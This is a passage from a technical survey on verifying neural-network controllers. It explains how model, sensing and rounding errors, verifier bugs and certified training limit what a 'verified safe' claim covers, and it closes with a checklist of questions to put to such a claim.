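Ladner and colleagues explain that the plant in the lsnc_relu benchmark is itself a shallow ReLU network, which the developers trained to imitate a planar drone. The 68 proofs that the leading tools found for this benchmark are about that network, so they apply to a drone only if the network predicts the drone's motion closely enough.

The standard remedy is to bound the model's error and add it to the model as a disturbance w:

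x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ ε at every step.

The verifier treats w as another input. If ε bounds the error, the computed sets contain every state the real plant can reach. In the scalar loop with k = 0.5, an ε of 0.1 increases the true set's half-width after five steps from 0.031 to 0.225. The state still provably stays within ±1.2, but it settles only to within 0.2 of zero, as in the earlier example with the same disturbance.

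Whether a passed check covers an error depends on where the error enters. Shen and Chou put sensing errors, modelling errors and disturbances into a single box around the starting state. In the scalar loop, widening the start set by 0.1 gives a half-width of only 0.034 after five steps. The resulting set covers an error in the starting state, but not a model that is wrong by up to 0.1 at every step.

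A worst-case ε for a learned model requires an assumption about how its error changes between measurements. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state–command pair is within r of a measured one, the error is at most the largest measured error plus L·r. With L = 2, r = 0.01 and a largest measured error of 0.03, ε is 0.05. If every variable has a range of length 1, this takes 50 measurements per variable, or 2,500 for one state and one command. Six states and two commands would take 39 trillion. The engineer also has to justify L from the physics of the machine. The bound ε holds only in the region that the measurements cover, so the verifier must check that each reachable set stays inside it.

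### Conformal error bounds

Conformal prediction does not need the assumption about L, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Xu, Serry and colleagues applied it to simulated runs of their car. The engineer runs the machine n times and records the largest one-step prediction error in each run. By the same ranking argument, a new run's largest error stays at or below the k-th smallest recorded error with probability at least k/(n + 1). With 999 runs, it stays at or below the 990th smallest recorded error with probability at least 99 percent.

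The verifier then uses that error as ε. Any run whose errors all stay below ε also stays inside the computed sets, so a passed check means that a new run is safe with probability at least 99 percent. Such a claim can mislead in several ways:

- The probability is an average over starting states. A rare start could fail every time without violating the guarantee.
- The new run has to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Retraining the controller changes which states it visits, so the engineer has to collect new runs. Wind and worn motors can invalidate the old ones too.
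- A bound that holds with 99 percent probability at each single step guarantees only 50 percent over 50 steps. Recording the largest error of a whole run avoids this.
- High confidence takes many runs. A 99.99 percent guarantee needs at least 9,999.

Some tools apply the same statistics to the network itself. According to the tool description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, NNV offers a conformal method for networks and input sets too large for its set-based methods, but the result is only probabilistic. "Verified with NNV" can therefore mean a proof or a statistical statement, depending on which method was used.

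### When the controller misreads the state

Most of the proofs for neural controllers assume that the network receives the true state x. In practice it receives an estimate x + e, where e is the sensing error, so the next state in the scalar loop becomes (1 − k)x − ke. If e can be as large as 0.1, the state ends up within 0.1 of zero for k = 0.5, but only within 0.3 for k = 1.5, because a larger k increases the effect of the sensing error.

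In November 2025, Lin and colleagues at Stanford and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory adapted the Hamilton–Jacobi grid method to such loops. They also compared the grid method with NNV. They let the sensing error e take any value within its limits at every moment. For a system in state x at time t, V(x, t) is the smallest distance to the unsafe set that such errors can cause before the horizon ends. A starting state with positive V is safe.

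The computation begins at the end of the horizon, where V is simply the current distance, and works backward. At each grid point it needs the error that lowers V fastest, which means minimising

∇V · f(x, π(x + e))

over all permitted e. For a simple controller a formula gives the answer. For a neural network, α,β-CROWN first bounds the commands that the network can give for any permitted e, and the method then assumes the worst command in that range. This can make a safe start look unsafe, but not the reverse, apart from the numerical error of the grid.

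Lin and colleagues' first case study is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The researchers measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and set limits that covered a chosen share of those errors. The starting state was provably safe for 20 seconds with limits that covered up to 99.68 percent of the errors.

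That figure applies to a single image, and a 20-second run at ten images a second contains 200. If the errors were independent, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least one fell outside the limits. One such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover that run. The errors were also measured on simulated images, and images of a real runway may produce larger errors.

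Each check took at most two seconds, so Lin and colleagues could use the method during design to test many pairs of steering gains. At 99.7 percent coverage, the original gains failed and others passed. The aircraft overcorrected and left the runway when the gain on sideways position was high. When the gain on heading was high, it drifted off course while its estimates showed it aligned with the centreline.

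The second case study is a lunar rover that drives in the dark to save energy. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres a second in each direction until it switches on its headlights, which reset the error to zero. Lin and colleagues checked a planner that optimises each move and a neural network that imitates it. α,β-CROWN took about half an hour on a GPU to bound the network over a grid of 100 million combinations of state and time. The set of dangerous starts was larger for the network than for the planner, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on it are loose. They used these results to derive a rule that switches on the headlights just before darkness becomes dangerous.

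They also simulated the planner 10,000 times from every grid state, with random errors. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, yet they missed many starting states from which the worst-case errors cause a collision. More runs would hardly have helped, because random errors tend to cancel out instead of all pushing the same way, as the worst-case errors do.

### Controllers that use cameras

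Lin and colleagues replace the taxiing aircraft's image network with an error limit instead of verifying it, so they show that the aircraft is safe as long as the estimates stay within that limit. Evidence for the limit has to come from elsewhere, such as conformal prediction on real flights.

Another option is to replace the camera with a generative network that produces the image the camera would capture. The linearizenn benchmark does this for a taxiing aircraft. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings, and passes its image to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of one per pixel, few enough for input splitting. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover glare or a parked vehicle that the generator never learned to draw.

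Methods that bound the pixels directly have so far covered only tiny changes. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor object classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by an amount on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

A real vehicle usually has more components than a sensor and a network. Rober notes that researchers have verified loops with neural estimators and controllers, but that existing methods cannot handle a loop that also contains an optimisation-based planner. These methods also leave out common components such as map-based localisation and adaptive control. If a claim covers "the autonomy system", the assessor should ask which components the verifier modelled.

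### Rounding and deployed code

Computers round after nearly every operation, so a property that holds for real numbers can fail in the deployed program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input about 0.000003 larger gives 0.93749994.

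The order of operations also matters. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs for which such differences broke properties that a complete verifier had declared proved. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, altered networks so that their behaviour depended on the precision and order of their arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, missed the altered behaviour in at least one case.

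Those networks were deliberately built as traps, so the result matters most when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. For an ordinary controller the differences are tiny, and the engineer can treat them as another disturbance. If rounding changes the scalar loop's next state by at most 0.00001, it widens the reachable set by at most 0.00002 on each side, which is harmless when the proof has a margin of 0.01. Rounding error is less clearly harmless for a Lyapunov condition with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because a single 32-bit operation on numbers near 1 can be off by 6 × 10⁻⁸.

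Outward rounding removes the need for such estimates if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and at the same precision as the deployed program. The verifier rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact real result. Szász and colleagues prove that, under this condition, it also contains the deployed program's result. The guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown or can vary. In their tests, the software library, the processor and the number of inputs in a batch could each change the outcome. A small controller on a single processor core can meet the condition more easily than a large image network on a GPU. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, is another option.

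Verifying the program itself would cover both rounding errors and coding mistakes, but the tools are far from ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11 percent of them and a wrong one on 3 percent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

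### Mistakes in the verifier

A verifier's algorithm can be sound while its code has bugs. These bugs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult problem. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides 26 small networks trained to have 206 hidden counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the requirement but that strong gradient searches fail to find. Any tool that reports the requirement as proved where one of these counterexamples exists must have a bug.

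The test exposed false proofs from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two had the same bug because both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. For layers that average neighbouring values in a sliding window, the library returned wrong bounds without warning unless the window moved by exactly its own width each time. The developers have since fixed the bug. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs in the test.

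Agreement between two tools is not always independent evidence, since they may share bounding code. A second verifier adds the most confidence when it shares none with the first.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, but only a false proof can make an unsafe controller look safe. SobolBox can report that a property holds on the basis of sampled outputs rather than a proof. Its developer says these results are not sound, but the competition's tables list them in the same "verified" column as proofs.

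A stronger remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that only the checker then has to be correct, but notes that Marabou's checker still uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for network verification that has itself been proved correct, and notes that tools with probabilistic guarantees do not yet have checkable proofs.

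Proof size is one obstacle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary proof steps, which adds 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time. Another obstacle is that proof-producing tools could not justify the simplified networks that many verifiers use for speed. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues split the task into a proof about the simplified network and a proof that it encloses the original. The competition does not yet require proofs, although its organisers list this as a long-term goal.

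Branch and bound could produce a certificate fairly easily. Any slopes between 0 and 1 and any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so a checker would not have to search for good ones. It could read the final list of boxes with their slopes and multipliers, confirm that the boxes cover the start set, and recompute one bound per box with outward rounding. For a closed loop, it would also have to check the plant's relaxations and the link from each step to the next.

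### The final weights

A low training loss is not a proof, so a sound check has to follow training in any case. Rober therefore proposes training on bounds that are not sound. In an early test, an approximate method guided by simulations took 0.33 seconds, compared with 31.8 seconds for sound bounds. "Trained with verification in the loop" therefore describes how a controller was trained and doesn't guarantee that it would pass a sound check.

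The check must also cover the exact weights the machine will run. In the scalar loop with the limit at 1.2, k = 2.19 passes with a worst next state of 1.19, but one more training update to k = 2.21 makes the controller unsafe. Fine-tuning the network or storing its weights with fewer digits after the check also changes the weights, so the engineer has to run the verifier again.

### Whether other verifiers benefit too

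Some effects of certified training should help any verifier. A larger margin lets a verifier succeed with looser bounds, and fewer unstable neurons mean it has fewer activations to relax. Other effects may help only one method. For example, interval bounds could verify the image classifiers that ordinary CROWN mostly could not.

The 2026 competition included several sets of networks trained with verification in mind. The table shows how many properties six of the tools proved.

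| Tool | Image classifiers from CORA's team | Certified image classifiers | Safety certificates for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 25 | 27 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 25 | 22 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 24 | 16 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 24 | 6 | 5 |
| CORA | 21 | 0 | 5 |
| SuperSimple | 21 | 0 | 0 |

CORA's developers trained some of the networks in the first set on ordinary images, some on intervals and some on zonotopes. Four other tools proved more of the properties than CORA did, so CORA was not the only tool that could verify these networks easily. But the published totals combine the results for all three kinds of training.

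The second set shows that certified training does not make a network easy for every tool to verify. The comparison favours α,β-CROWN, because the set's proposer picked the 60 problems by that tool's running times, and it had already settled 42 of them with a longer time limit. Even so, α,β-CROWN had left up to 14 percent of one network's test images undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

None of these sets compares the same controller with and without certified training. The closest test is the pair of navigation controllers in the 2026 competition for control systems, where CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all did better on the set-trained controller. The benefit carried over to tools with quite different methods, but this is only one pair of networks on one task.

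### Questions to put to a claim

| Ask about | What the answer should state |
|---|---|
| Start set | The range of every state variable, next to the range in which the machine really starts. A proved region can be a tiny share of the states considered, as with the drones in the stability proofs. |
| Horizon | The time in seconds, and whether the proof covers the motion between updates. |
| Disturbance | The limits on wind, model error and sensing error, and whether they apply at every step or only at the start. |
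| Model | Whether it comes from physics or from data, how large its error is, where that figure holds, and whether it is a worst case or a statistical bound. |
| Verifier | The tool, version and mode, its precision, whether it checked the deployed weights, and whether an independent tool or proof checker confirmed the result. |
| Time limit | How many cases remained undecided, and how much splitting and tuning people did by hand. |
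| Performance | The result on the original task next to the best unverified controller. In lane following, for example, the verified controller of Wu and colleagues gave up 44 percent of the reward. |

The answers can change a claim considerably. "The drone is verified safe for 50 steps" is a fair short description of one result by Wu and colleagues. The full result is that a learned ReLU model of a planar drone avoids fixed obstacles for 50 steps (one second) from every state in the start set, if the controller reads the state exactly, uses the right one of four networks for its starting region, and computes without rounding errors large enough to matter.
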